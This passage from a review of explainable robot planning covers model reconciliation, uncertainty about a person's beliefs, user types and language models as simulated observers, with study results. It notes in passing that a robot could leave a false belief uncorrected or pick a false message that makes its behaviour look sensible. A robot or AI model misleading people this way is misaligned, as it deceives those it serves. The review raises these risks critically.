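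The search is the same for every value of $\alpha$, so the robot can do most of the computation in advance and adjust the trade-off later. But computation time grows quickly with the number of differences. In one rover problem, a simplified version of the planner took 1.8 seconds with two differences, 126 seconds with seven, and almost 18 minutes with ten. The simplified version examines only one optimal plan in each model, so it can miss good compromises.

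On the rescue maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used in a study with people, the plans had these averages:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 |

Moving from the robot's best plan to the compromise saved an average of 1.5 corrections and added 3 units of cost. Moving from the compromise to the plan with the fewest corrections saved one more but added 7.5 units. If these were three plans for one problem, the compromise would be the best choice for any $\alpha$ between about 0.13 and 0.5. But the averages come from different sets of maps, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off.

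The number of corrections is also a rough measure of how hard an explanation is to understand. Chakraborti and colleagues use it to measure both the listener's effort and the resources needed to send the message, but a robot with a weak radio link may need a different measure from one with an impatient listener.

### Do people understand the corrections?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues published the study in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2019 follow-up with the same main title as the original paper. The study has two parts, both based on 12 rescue maps.

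In the first part, people played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan, and a teammate's faulty map. They had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the faulty map. Twelve people received only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones.

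People can therefore work out which corrections matter, but they may not leave out the rest unless they have a reason to be brief. The maps were small enough that listing everything took little effort. The experiment can't show that people would choose to explain plans through differences between models, because participants were instructed to mark such differences. They mostly agreed that the changes were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the costs of the plan and an alternative.

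In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their own map, knew that the robot's map might be different, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for skipping a map. They also heard that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible.

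Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They could also usually tell when an explanation showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best one. These results support the central claim of model reconciliation, that people can use corrections to a model to re-evaluate a plan. But the results cover only corrections to a map, which are easier to picture than a new precondition for a robot's arm.

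People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map, which was sensible given the scoring. Someone who answers without help and is right with probability $p$ can expect $70p-20$ points, while someone who asks and then answers correctly gets 45. Asking is therefore worthwhile for anyone less than 93% sure, even ignoring the possible 400-point loss.

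People also often didn't ask when the plan was suboptimal on their map, although the theory predicted that they would. The 2019 paper reports that this happened about 40% of the time. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, which reports on the same 27 people, gives 20–25%, apparently from two of the maps. Both papers suggest that people couldn't always work out that a better plan existed.

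On those two maps, people asked about compromise plans roughly as often as they asked about the robot's best plans. The theory predicts this, since both look suboptimal until the robot has explained them. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who usually asked and those who seldom did, so a single value of $\alpha$ probably wouldn't suit everyone.

The experimenters had given participants their maps, so the robot knew what the participants believed about the building. In a real rescue, once a commander has heard radio reports or seen smoke from a window, the robot can't be sure what the commander still believes.

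### Sixteen possible commanders

A robot can represent its uncertainty with an annotated model, which marks some preconditions, effects or facts as possible but not certain. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati use such a model for what the person may believe. Each uncertain condition is either in the person's mental model or not, so $k$ of them give $2^k$ possible models, which is more than a million when $k$ is 20.

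If the robot thinks that condition $f$ is in the mental model with probability $p(f)$, the probability of a particular model $M_i$ is

$$P(M_i)=\prod_{f\in M_i}p(f)\prod_{f\notin M_i}\big(1-p(f)\big),$$

where $f$ runs over the uncertain conditions. With four conditions and 90% confidence about each, the most likely model has a probability of $0.9^4$, or 0.66. An explanation designed only for that model could fail about a third of the time. The formula also treats the conditions as independent, but a commander who has missed one report about the building may well have missed others.

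The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works. An explanation with a robustness of 1 works in all of them, and Sreedharan and colleagues call it conformant. They illustrate it with a different rescue map, on which the robot has to get from P1 to P5. The robot is unsure whether the commander believes four things:

- the path from P1 to P9 is clear
- the path from P4 to P5 is clear
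- the robot can use its hands
- the robot needs its hands to clear rubble

This makes sixteen possible models. The conformant explanation is that the robot can't use its hands, that it would need them to clear rubble, and that the path from P1 to P9 isn't clear. These facts settle three of the four conditions and leave two possible models, which differ only on whether the path from P4 to P5 is clear. The robot's plan is optimal in both, so the commander's belief about that path doesn't matter.

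The published description is inconsistent about the path from P1 to P9. According to the text, the commander wrongly believes the path is unusable, but the robot then tells the commander that the path isn't clear. The example makes sense if the path really is blocked and the robot doesn't know whether the commander has heard.

### Checking two models instead of sixteen

The robot doesn't have to plan in every possible model. It can check the two extremes:

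1. The most permissive model makes the task as easy as possible. It includes every uncertain starting fact and every uncertain helpful effect, but none of the uncertain preconditions, delete effects or goals.
2. The least permissive model makes the opposite choice each time, so the task is as hard as possible.

If the robot's plan works in the least permissive model, it works in every possible model. If it is also optimal in the most permissive model, it is optimal in all of them, because any better plan in another model would also work in the most permissive one. Both extremes are possible models, so a plan that fails either check is unsuitable for at least one person the robot might be talking to.

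In the most permissive model of the rescue example, both paths are clear and the robot can remove rubble, so the commander can think of a better plan than the robot's. Saying that P1–P9 is blocked rules out one shortcut. To rule out clearing rubble, the robot has to say both that it can't use its hands and that clearing rubble takes hands, because the commander may not know the latter. None of these three statements makes the robot's own plan easier to carry out, so the plan must already have worked in the least permissive model.

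The robot searches for corrections as before, but applies both checks after each one. The first check requires finding an optimal plan, which can be slow, while the second only requires running through the robot's own plan. The search also has to consider more corrections, because it includes every difference between the robot's model and either extreme.

The most permissive model can combine beliefs that nobody would hold at the same time. In a model of a robot stacking blocks, for example, the same block might be both in the robot's hand and on the table. The robot may then correct a misunderstanding that no person could have.

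The same method works for a group of people who hold different beliefs. The robot can treat each person's model as one possibility and look for a single explanation that satisfies everyone. Each person may then have to listen to corrections meant for someone else.

The same problem arises with a single listener. In the rescue example, the commander already knew that the robot needed its hands to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that such redundant information could annoy people and reduce their trust. They first suggest penalizing corrections about uncertain conditions, so that the search prefers to correct beliefs the person certainly holds. However, those corrections are sometimes not enough.

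*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) sets a lower standard.

 An explanation only has to raise the probability that the person accepts the claim in question:

$$P_h(\varphi\mid\mathcal{E}) > P_h(\varphi).$$

If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the commander accepts its route as the best, a message that raises that chance to 30% already counts as an explanation. Such explanations can be much shorter than conformant ones, but they may leave the person unconvinced.

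### Asking first

The robot can also reduce its uncertainty by asking what the person believes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the simplest version in their book: the robot turns each correction about an uncertain condition into a question and gives the correction only if the answer calls for it. This avoids telling people what they already know, but it hardly saves time, because asking whether the commander knows that clearing rubble requires hands is no quicker than saying so.

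Questions are more useful when one answer makes several corrections unnecessary. In the book's example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If they do, the robot's plan is optimal in every model that remains possible, so it doesn't need to explain anything. If they don't, it has to give the full conformant explanation.

An ordinary search would never choose this question, because it adds up the costs of both possible answers. Suppose that the question counts as one statement and the full explanation as three. The question then costs $1+0+3=4$, which is worse than explaining at once. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the more expensive answer:

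$$\text{cost of the two answers}=\min(c_1,c_2)+\gamma\max(c_1,c_2).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the total is $1+0+1.5=2.5$, and the robot asks. The robot could decide more directly by using the annotated model's probabilities. If the commander knows about the collapse with probability $q$, asking leads to $1+3(1-q)$ statements on average, which is fewer than three when $q$ is above one third.

In a faster version of the search, the robot guesses what the person believes and finds an explanation that would work if the guesses were right. It then asks the person to confirm the guesses. If the person does, the robot can give the explanation immediately or use the answers to look for a shorter one. Otherwise, it rules out the wrong guesses and continues searching.

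Questions can also help the robot leave a mistake uncorrected. If a commander's false belief makes the robot's plan look optimal, the shortest explanation doesn't correct it. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amount to lying by omission, although people also choose what to mention in their explanations. In a rescue, that false belief might affect the commander's next decision.

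Sometimes a system can't ask the person what they believe. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system for reporting to a worker who takes over an unfinished task. The report has to be ready before anyone knows who that worker will be, so the system concentrates on getting the state of the task right and doesn't try to model the reader.

### Learning from an argument

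Yes-or-no questions work if the robot already has a short list of things the person might believe. In an ordinary conversation, people are often only partly convinced, and they give reasons of their own. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, proposed learning from such exchanges. They developed the method further in 2025, under the name Persona, in a paper by Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*

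Persona starts with a list of possible models of the person, all equally likely. Whenever either side presents an argument $A$, it estimates the probability $p$ that the person gives to the argument and updates each model $m$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m)=p\,P(m\mid A)+(1-p)\,P(m\mid \text{not }A).$$

The models that fit the argument now have a total probability of $p$, and the others have a total of $1-p$. Within each group, the models' relative probabilities stay the same.

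People don't necessarily state their confidence as an accurate probability, so Persona first converts it. The conversion is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The shape of the conversion depends on two numbers, which Persona fits to each person's earlier answers.

The paper's example has eight possible models. The assistant presents an argument that fits two of them, and the person rates their confidence in it at 0.6, which converts to a probability of 0.67. The person then replies with an argument that fits two other models, with a probability of 0.9.

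| Models | At the start | After the assistant's argument | After the person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that fit the assistant's argument | 0.125 each | 0.335 each | 0.038 each |
| Two that fit the reply | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.45 each |
| Four others | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.006 each |

The latest argument has a strong influence because the models that fit it receive a total probability of $p$, however unlikely they were before. Earlier arguments still affect the relative probabilities among the models that fit and among those that don't.

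For the 2025 paper, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 184. Participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue by how likely they seemed. Persona predicted each ranking from the conversation and the person's earlier rankings.

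Persona's predictions matched people's rankings significantly better than two older methods did in every round tested. In rounds two to four, it also beat two simpler versions of itself, one that used the same conversion for everyone and one that used no conversion. In round five, neither advantage was significant ($p=0.64$ and $p=0.43$). Persona did no better than the version without conversion at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments ($p=0.57$). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from updating the model during the conversation, with less coming from adapting the conversion to each person.

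The 2024 study was similar, with usable data from 143 participants and up to three rounds. The method's predicted rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the actual rankings in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler methods. It still didn't closely predict many people's rankings.

Choosing a venue is also easier to model than a robot's plan. There were only four views to rank, and the researchers had written both the views and the counterarguments in advance. A robot's annotated model could have thousands of versions, and a person might object for a reason that none of them contains. Tang and colleagues also point out that when someone has little confidence in an argument, the method can't tell which part they doubt. A commander who rejects "the path is blocked, so I have to go round" may doubt that the path is blocked, or that a blocked path means the robot has to go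 round.

### Letting the person correct the robot

A person's question can reveal what they believe. Someone who asks a robot why it can't pick up the green cup presumably thinks that the cup is there and that the robot knows how to grasp it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to find the relevant difference between the robot's beliefs and the person's, without modelling everything the person believes.

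Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It has a database of objects it can recognise, a model of the objects it currently sees, and a list of actions with their preconditions. When the user asks why something isn't possible, a language model extracts the object and action from the question and looks for them in the robot's models:

1. If the object isn't in the database, the robot explains that it doesn't know such objects.
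2. If the action is in fact possible, the robot says so.
3. If the robot knows the object but can't currently see one, it says that.
4. If a precondition is missing, the robot names it. If the action isn't on the list at all, the robot explains that it has never learned it.

The planning methods change only the person's model, whereas here the person can object to the explanation and correct the robot. If the robot says it can't put a mug in the microwave because the door is closed, and the person replies that the door is open, the robot changes its own model. If the robot has overlooked an object, a model that can interpret images may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Such corrections are useful when the robot's sensors are wrong, but the robot accepts what the person says about preconditions without checking, so a person who is wrong about the door could introduce an error.

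Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded or constructed situations, running each three times.

| Task | Situations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot doesn't see an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain a missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to find an object | 16 | 78.1% |

A model given the camera image but not the robot's own models did considerably worse on all three tasks. This makes sense, since a picture of a kitchen doesn't show what the robot believes about it.

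Many of the errors with preconditions came from the robot's vocabulary. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4%. The scores average the judgements of one author and the language model that produced the answers, which agreed closely, though neither was an independent judge.

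The experimenters played the user in the trials with the real robot. They knew how the robot worked and what kind of question it could handle, so we can't tell from these trials whether its intended users would find the explanations helpful. The method also explains only why a single action isn't possible. Besch and colleagues leave to future work the problem of explaining why a whole plan is best.

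### What the listener has to do

These methods depend heavily on a shared vocabulary, as the cabinet example shows. A correction such as "driving requires a tucked arm" helps only if the person knows what the robot counts as tucked. Sreedharan and colleagues' annotated models express the person's beliefs in the robot's terms, and Tang and colleagues assume that both sides build their arguments from the same set of statements. A language model can translate ordinary words into the robot's terms, but it can't add a distinction that is missing from the robot's model.

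The methods that ask questions also need truthful answers. The search for a short explanation discards every model that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the person's real model. A commander might falsely claim to have known about a collapsed path to avoid seeming badly informed. The wording of a question can also change a person's beliefs before they answer, because asking whether they are aware that a path has collapsed tells them that it has. Tang and colleagues' method tolerates wrong answers better because it lowers the probability of a model without ruling it out, but it assumes that people state their confidence consistently.

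Finally, a complete explanation guarantees that the plan is optimal in the corrected mental model, but the person may not realize that it is. The definition assumes that people can plan as well as the robot, and the rescue study suggests that they sometimes can't, even on a simple map. Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For tasks that combine discrete actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, so even the robot may be unable to check that its explanation is complete.

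Some participants in the rescue study avoided this difficulty when they played the robot. They compared the plan with one or two alternatives their teammate probably had in mind, and explained why those would be less efficient or wouldn't work, so the teammate had only a few plans to compare. A robot could do the same if it knew which alternatives the person was considering, and it could find out by asking what they would have done instead.

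## What can a robot assume about a person it has no data on?

A robot may have to explain itself to someone it has just met, before it has seen them act or heard their questions. In place of data about that person, researchers have tried using feedback from other people, a set of user types, a simplified version of the robot's own model, and language models that play the observer. How well each substitute works depends on how closely it resembles the new person.

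### Borrowing other people's reactions

Zhang and colleagues' labelling model predicts whether an action will make sense to people. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues trained a similar model that also predicts how explanations change people's minds.

In one example, a warehouse robot carries packages from racks to a dispatch chute. It visits a station whenever it needs to recharge or picks up a fragile box, which must pass inspection there. A new employee who doesn't know this rule will wonder why a robot with a full battery makes the detour.

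If the employee pointed out the puzzling step, the robot could state facts about it, but it would have to predict which fact would make the step understandable to them. Suppose the robot is going to recharge. Telling the employee that the station charges batteries won't help if they think the battery is already full.

The labelling model $L$ therefore takes one step of the robot's behaviour and the set of messages $E$ that the person has received. It returns 1 if the step will make sense and 0 if it won't. The robot chooses the messages that minimise

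$$\text{cost}(E)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-L(\text{step}_i,E)\big).$$

The sum counts the steps that remain puzzling, and $\alpha$ sets how much each of them matters compared with the cost of the messages.

Suppose each message carries a penalty of 1, $\alpha$ is 3, and the visit to the station is the only puzzling step. Saying nothing gives a total penalty of 3. Saying that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection gives 2. But if people who hear only the inspection rule can work out that the box must be fragile, one message is enough and the total is 1. The model that Sreedharan and colleagues trained on people's answers predicted that they could. Correcting an explicit mental model would have taken more messages, even with the smallest complete set of corrections, because that method doesn't allow for such guesses.

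The paper acknowledges that the method can work with false messages. A lie that was easy to communicate and made the detour look sensible would score as well as the real reason, so the designer has to make sure the robot's list of messages contains only facts.

The answers came from 45 people on Mechanical Turk. They read the same facts about the robot, took a short test on those facts, and watched the robot make eight trips with a full battery and a fragile box. After the first trip, they began receiving messages from a list of seven, in random order. The researchers excluded the seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first trip. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's labels scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing.

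This score is hard to interpret. Most steps on a short route probably look sensible anyway, so a model that labeled every step "sensible" might also have scored well. The paper doesn't report how many steps looked sensible. A better test for a robot that meets new people would hold back all of one person's labels at a time, and the paper doesn't specify whether this test did.

A working robot can't leave out people who don't react like the rest. Sreedharan and colleagues did, but they wanted to find out only whether people with the same background react similarly enough for a model to learn from them. The seven people they removed were 16% of those they recruited and had read the same instructions as everyone else. Some of them may not have been paying attention, and the researchers expect fewer such cases among experts or people who care whether the robot succeeds.

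### An average that suits nobody

Sreedharan and colleagues state that they assume the new person's mental model is similar to those of the people who provided the labels. Suppose instead that the warehouse has a day shift and a night shift of equal size. The day shift knows that one aisle is closed but not that fragile boxes need inspection, while the night shift knows about the inspections but not the closed aisle. The robot plans to go around the closed aisle and stop at the inspection station, so each employee is puzzled by one step and needs one message to explain it.

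In the pooled labels, each of these two steps makes sense to half the employees. If the robot plans with that proportion, it calculates that each message will remove half a puzzling step on average, which is worth $0.5\alpha$, at a cost of 1. It will therefore send neither message if $\alpha$ is below 2 and both if $\alpha$ is above 2.

| What the robot says | Effect on each employee | Cost if $\alpha=1.5$ | Cost if $\alpha=3$ |
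|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One puzzling step | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both messages | One unnecessary message | 2 | 2 |
| The message they need | No puzzling steps or unnecessary messages | 1 | 1 |

The last row is best for everyone, but no value of $\alpha$ leads to it. Although the pooled model is accurate about the workforce as a whole, it is wrong about every employee. More labels wouldn't help unless the robot could also tell which shift someone belonged to.

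### Recognising types of people

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, propose that a robot should learn a separate labelling model for each type of user and then work out which type it is dealing with. The robot doesn't need to know the types in advance. It finds them as follows:

1. Observers say whether various steps would make sense to them if they had received certain messages.
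2. The robot trains a labelling model for each observer and uses it to find the smallest set of messages that would make all the steps sensible to that person.
3. It groups observers who need similar messages.
4. It trains one labelling model for each group, using the labels of everyone in it.

To choose the number of groups, the robot counts disagreements within groups, which are cases where two members received the same messages but labelled the same step differently. It picks the number beyond which adding more groups hardly reduces this count.

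When the robot meets a new person, it starts with a probability $b(t)$ for each type $t$. The person sees the plan one step at a time and labels the steps so far. If $l_i$ is the label for step $i$, the robot updates the probabilities with

$$b_{\text{new}}(t)\ \propto\ b_{\text{old}}(t)\prod_{i}P(l_i\mid \text{step}_i,E,t).$$

In the warehouse, the robot could drive to the station without explaining why. Suppose 90% of the day shift would find this puzzling, but only 10% of the night shift. If the employee is puzzled, the probability that they are on the day shift rises from 50% to 90%. Delaying an explanation can therefore reveal who needs one.

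However, the formula uses the labels of all earlier steps again at every update. If the employee then sees a step that both shifts find sensible and leaves the first label unchanged, the probability rises to 0.99 without any new evidence. Someone who labelled an early step carelessly could lead the robot to classify them as the wrong type.

Soni and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in two settings, a grid of four rooms and a disaster area where a robot evacuates a victim. The disaster area had five types of supervisor, each with two false beliefs. For example, one type thought that refuelling was pointless and that the robot might break down in a puddle. The table shows the average number of messages plus puzzling steps. A step that remains puzzling counts again every time the robot shows the person another step.

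| What the robot knows | Four rooms | Disaster area |
|---|---|---|
| The person's type | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| The possible types, but not which one the person is | 1.17 | 2.66 |
| One labelling model for everyone | 7.95 | 13.79 |

The robot with one model for everyone did badly because most of its messages were the wrong ones, not because it sent too few. In the disaster area, its total cost rose by about 1 whenever the cost of a message rose by 0.5, at least up to a message cost of 1.5. This suggests that it sent about two messages per plan, slightly more than the robot that knew the person's type.

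The grouping method found the right types in all but one case, where it merged two types of observer because neither objected to any step they saw. A robot can't tell types of observer apart until it does something they disagree about.

Soni and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people. Half received explanations based on the robot's current guess about their type. The other half received conformant explanations, which were meant to make the plan sensible to all five types.

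| | Conformant explanations | Personalised explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Score on a quiz about the robot, out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Surprisingly, conformant explanations left more unexpected steps, even though they should have covered everyone. Perhaps people overlooked the message they needed among the irrelevant ones.

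The study shows that personalised explanations can help if the types are right. It doesn't show that people come in types, because the researchers assigned each participant a type and told them what to believe. The labelling models came from simulated observers. Ten possible false beliefs allow 1,024 different supervisors, and the robot's types covered five of them. Someone who thought that both first aid and refuelling were pointless would have fit none of these types. Soni and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to drop the assumption of a fixed set of types.

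### Starting from the person's own suggestion

A puzzled person often asks why the robot didn't follow some other plan. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, use that plan to estimate what the person doesn't know. They assume the person's mental model is a simplified version of the robot's model that leaves some facts out of every precondition, effect and goal. With fewer conditions, more plans seem possible, so the person may suggest one that wouldn't work.

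For example, a rover on Mars has to collect a rock sample. It drives to its lander to recharge before going to the rock, because taking the sample requires a battery level above 75%. The rover also has solar cells, but they work only when its panels are active, and the panels are inactive. A person may know about both the battery requirement and the solar cells' need for active panels, only one of them, or neither, which gives four possible models of the person.

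| Who asks | What they suggest | What they don't know | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission operator | Drive straight to the rock and take the sample | That taking a sample requires a battery level above 75% | The battery requirement, and that the rover can recharge at the lander |
| Engineer | Charge from the solar cells near the rock, then take the sample | That the solar cells need active panels | That the panels aren't active |

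The operator's plan works in two of the four models, both without the battery requirement. The robot can't tell from this plan whether the operator knows about the panels, but it doesn't need to, because the plan doesn't use them. In general, the robot can check an explanation in the most simplified models that fit the suggestion. A fact that rules out the plan in those models also rules it out in every more detailed one, because adding facts can't make the plan work again. Under these assumptions, the robot can find the shortest explanation for this person without knowing exactly what they believe.

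One fact is always enough to rule out a single unworkable plan. In tests on five standard planning domains, ruling out four plans took between 1.7 and 2.3 facts on average. But explaining a fact means describing everything it changes in the robot's model. One fact changed about four things in the rover problems and 51 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Explanations also get longer when the person's plan would work but be less efficient than the robot's. In four other domains, these explanations needed between 4 and 6.6 facts on average.

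The method requires little prior knowledge of the person, but it answers only the question they asked. Once the operator knows about the battery, they may suggest the solar cells. The method can also handle false beliefs if the robot assumes that the person may have misunderstood any fact in its model. The robot then has to explain the relevant facts in full, including parts the person may already know.

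A person's suggestion can also reveal how much detail they can follow. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) demonstrates this with a Fetch robot that puts away groceries and needs help getting a sugar jar onto a high shelf. When a lay user asks why it doesn't finish the job itself, the robot explains that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert suggests a particular grip, the robot explains that holding the jar near the bottom would make its arm hit the table.

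### Does leaving things out make explanations easier?

The 2021 paper also tested whether people find simplified explanations less demanding. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Nobody told them what each action required. When they tried something impossible, half saw an explanation with the full model of the game, and the other half saw a simplified one.

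Students with the simplified explanations took 164 seconds on average to finish, compared with 201 for the others. They rated their workload at 8.4 out of 20, compared with 10.1, and lower mental demand accounted for most of the difference. But they rated their own performance slightly worse. The paper doesn't report a statistical test for any of these results, and each group had only 14 people.

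The study also left out the central part of the method, which is inferring what a person knows. The program chose the simplification based on the move that had just failed, and the students were controlling a character rather than watching a robot. The results therefore give some support to shorter explanations, but they don't show that a robot can find the right level for a particular person.

Newer evidence is consistent with the general idea. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), 99 people worked with explanations that left out irrelevant details, grouped details together, did both or did neither. The type of explanation affected how quickly people answered (p = 0.001) and, less clearly, how accurately (p = 0.049), but had no significant effect on their confidence. So a robot that judged explanations by people's confidence might not detect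 which ones helped.

Some people know all the facts but can't work out what follows from them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati also apply model simplification to this problem in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*.

### Language models in place of observers

A robot can use a language model to judge a plan before anyone sees it, without labels from the robot's users. In 2023, Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged plain descriptions much as people did, but small changes to the text made its judgments less like theirs. Those tests are now mainly of historical interest, and there doesn't seem to be a published repeat with current models.

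Verma and colleagues also put a label on a real Fetch robot saying the robot wasn't legible, in print too small for people to read. Of the 20 people who watched the video, 85% still correctly judged that the robot's movement revealed its goal. Given a blurred version of the video, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images responded that it couldn't see the robot acting, but still didn't conclude that an observer couldn't judge the movement either.

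One of their tests is less convincing. GPT-4 switched between "yes" and "no" when they asked it the same question ten times, but they had set the randomness of its answers to the maximum, which is meant to make answers vary.

More recent comparisons with people don't involve task plans. The closest is *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), which used transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot with an animated face. The researchers gave the transcripts to five language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each model to take the robot's role and judge how the person had felt. They compared the models' answers with the people's own ratings.

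The models were fairly good at recognising enjoyment, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.72. For strangeness, the correlations had the wrong sign, between −0.44 and −0.67. The conversations the models rated as most comfortable tended to be those people had found strangest. Lockwood and colleagues think the models treated engagement as comfort. The comparison required reversing the strangeness scale, and an error in that step would produce the same pattern, so it is worth ruling out. In four live conversations with another robot, though, the language model also rated strangeness much lower than people did, at 1.25 out of 5 instead of 3.5.

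Strangeness is the closest of these ratings to what a robot needs to know about its plan. The models also gave nearly the same answers each time, so asking one of them repeatedly wouldn't have revealed the problem. Language models may do better as outside observers. Lockwood and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wachowiak and colleagues in which models judged scenes between people and robots. Their judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.83, although they were too positive and the models interpreted videos poorly.

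High correlations with average ratings can hide the problem of the two shifts. In Lockwood and colleagues' study, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.12 for people's. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar difference for explanations of why a system recommended an item. Average ratings from people and language models were mostly close, but people disagreed with each other much more than the models did. A robot that relied on the models' ratings could learn that an explanation was good on average without learning that some people found it useless.

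Language models can also exaggerate people's preferences. In the same study, both people and models gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and harder to read, but difficulty correlated more strongly with the models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.31). A robot that adjusted its explanations to get higher ratings from a language model might make them more complicated than its users would like.

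In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found signs of bias and a lack of depth when GPT-4o replaced 30 people whose preferences a program was trying to learn. They present this as a case study of how difficult such comparisons are, not as evidence for or against simulated participants in general.

A designer could ask a language model to play several kinds of people instead of one average person. But according to the research reviewed in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated answers depend on the model, the persona, the prompt's wording, the order of the options and the answer format. Good results with one prompt therefore don't show that a slightly different prompt will work.

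The designer also has to know what to put in the persona. If the prompt says that an employee has never heard of the inspection rule, a capable model can probably predict that the visit to the station will puzzle them. But the robot still doesn't know whether the employee in front of it has heard of the rule. A language model might be more useful for suggesting what people could believe, as a first set of types for a method like Soni and colleagues'. The robot would then have to use the employee's reactions to choose between them.

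## Do people's ratings measure expectations, and do those expectations last?

Someone who marks a robot's action as not making sense may have expected it and disliked it, but most of the methods described so far assume the person didn't expect it. Even an accurate record of what someone expected can go out of date, because people keep learning about a robot as they watch it.

### Wanting and expecting

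Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that vacuums while people are asleep. One resident may object because they don't want the noise, which is a preference. Another may object because they never thought anyone would design a robot to vacuum at odd hours, which is an expectation. A person can have either without the other:

| | Wants quiet at night | Doesn't mind the noise |
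|---|---|---|
| Expected the robot to vacuum at night | Annoyed, not surprised | Neither annoyed nor surprised |
| Expected the robot to wait until morning | Annoyed and surprised | Surprised, not annoyed |

If an experimenter asked these four residents whether the vacuuming made sense, three of them might say no. A robot that learned from their answers would stop vacuuming at night in all three homes. That would be right for the two who want quiet. The third was only surprised, and might have been satisfied with an explanation, for example that electricity is cheaper at night. The same explanation wouldn't help the resident who expected the noise and hated it, because they have no false belief to correct.

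Chakraborti and colleagues think the distinction between what people want and what they expect may not matter to the planning algorithm, which has to weigh the robot's model against the observer's in either case. For motion there is often no difference, since people both want and expect a short path. But the distinction does affect what an experiment shows. They call the designs of the rating studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues "noticeably susceptible" to confusing the two, so the higher ratings for the block towers, the car and the delivery robot could reflect approval as well as expectation. The observer's model for the car even began with a survey about what a car should do.

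### Asking before and after

A study could separate the two by asking about them at different times:

1. Participants see the starting situation and the goal, and predict what the robot will do next. They earn money for correct predictions, which gives them a reason not to answer with what they would like.
2. They watch what the robot does.
3. They rate how much they approve of it.

The experimenter could also try to change participants' predictions without changing their approval, or the reverse. Telling half the participants that the manufacturer has set the robot to clean at night should change their predictions. Telling half of them that the resident is a light sleeper, and that the robot doesn't know this, should mainly change their approval. Making a prediction may affect how people judge what they see next, so some participants should give only the approval rating.

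A search found no published studies of task plans that ask people for a prediction before an action and approval after it, though there may be some. Fisac and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's route and to say which robot they preferred, but those preferences were for whole robots, not particular actions. Dragan and Srinivasa's study of familiarisation, described in detail in Dragan's thesis, comes close for motion. They recorded what people expected before seeing the robot move, and asked them separately whether the movement made sense.

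### Getting used to how a robot moves

The study tested whether watching HERB reach for a bottle helps people predict how it will reach next time. In each test, participants looked at a picture of the robot and the bottle, spent a minute imagining how the arm would move, and described it. They then watched videos of three different movements and picked the one they had expected, or "none". After six of these tests, they went through a training phase, in which they watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 different places and tried to learn how it moved. They then took six more tests.

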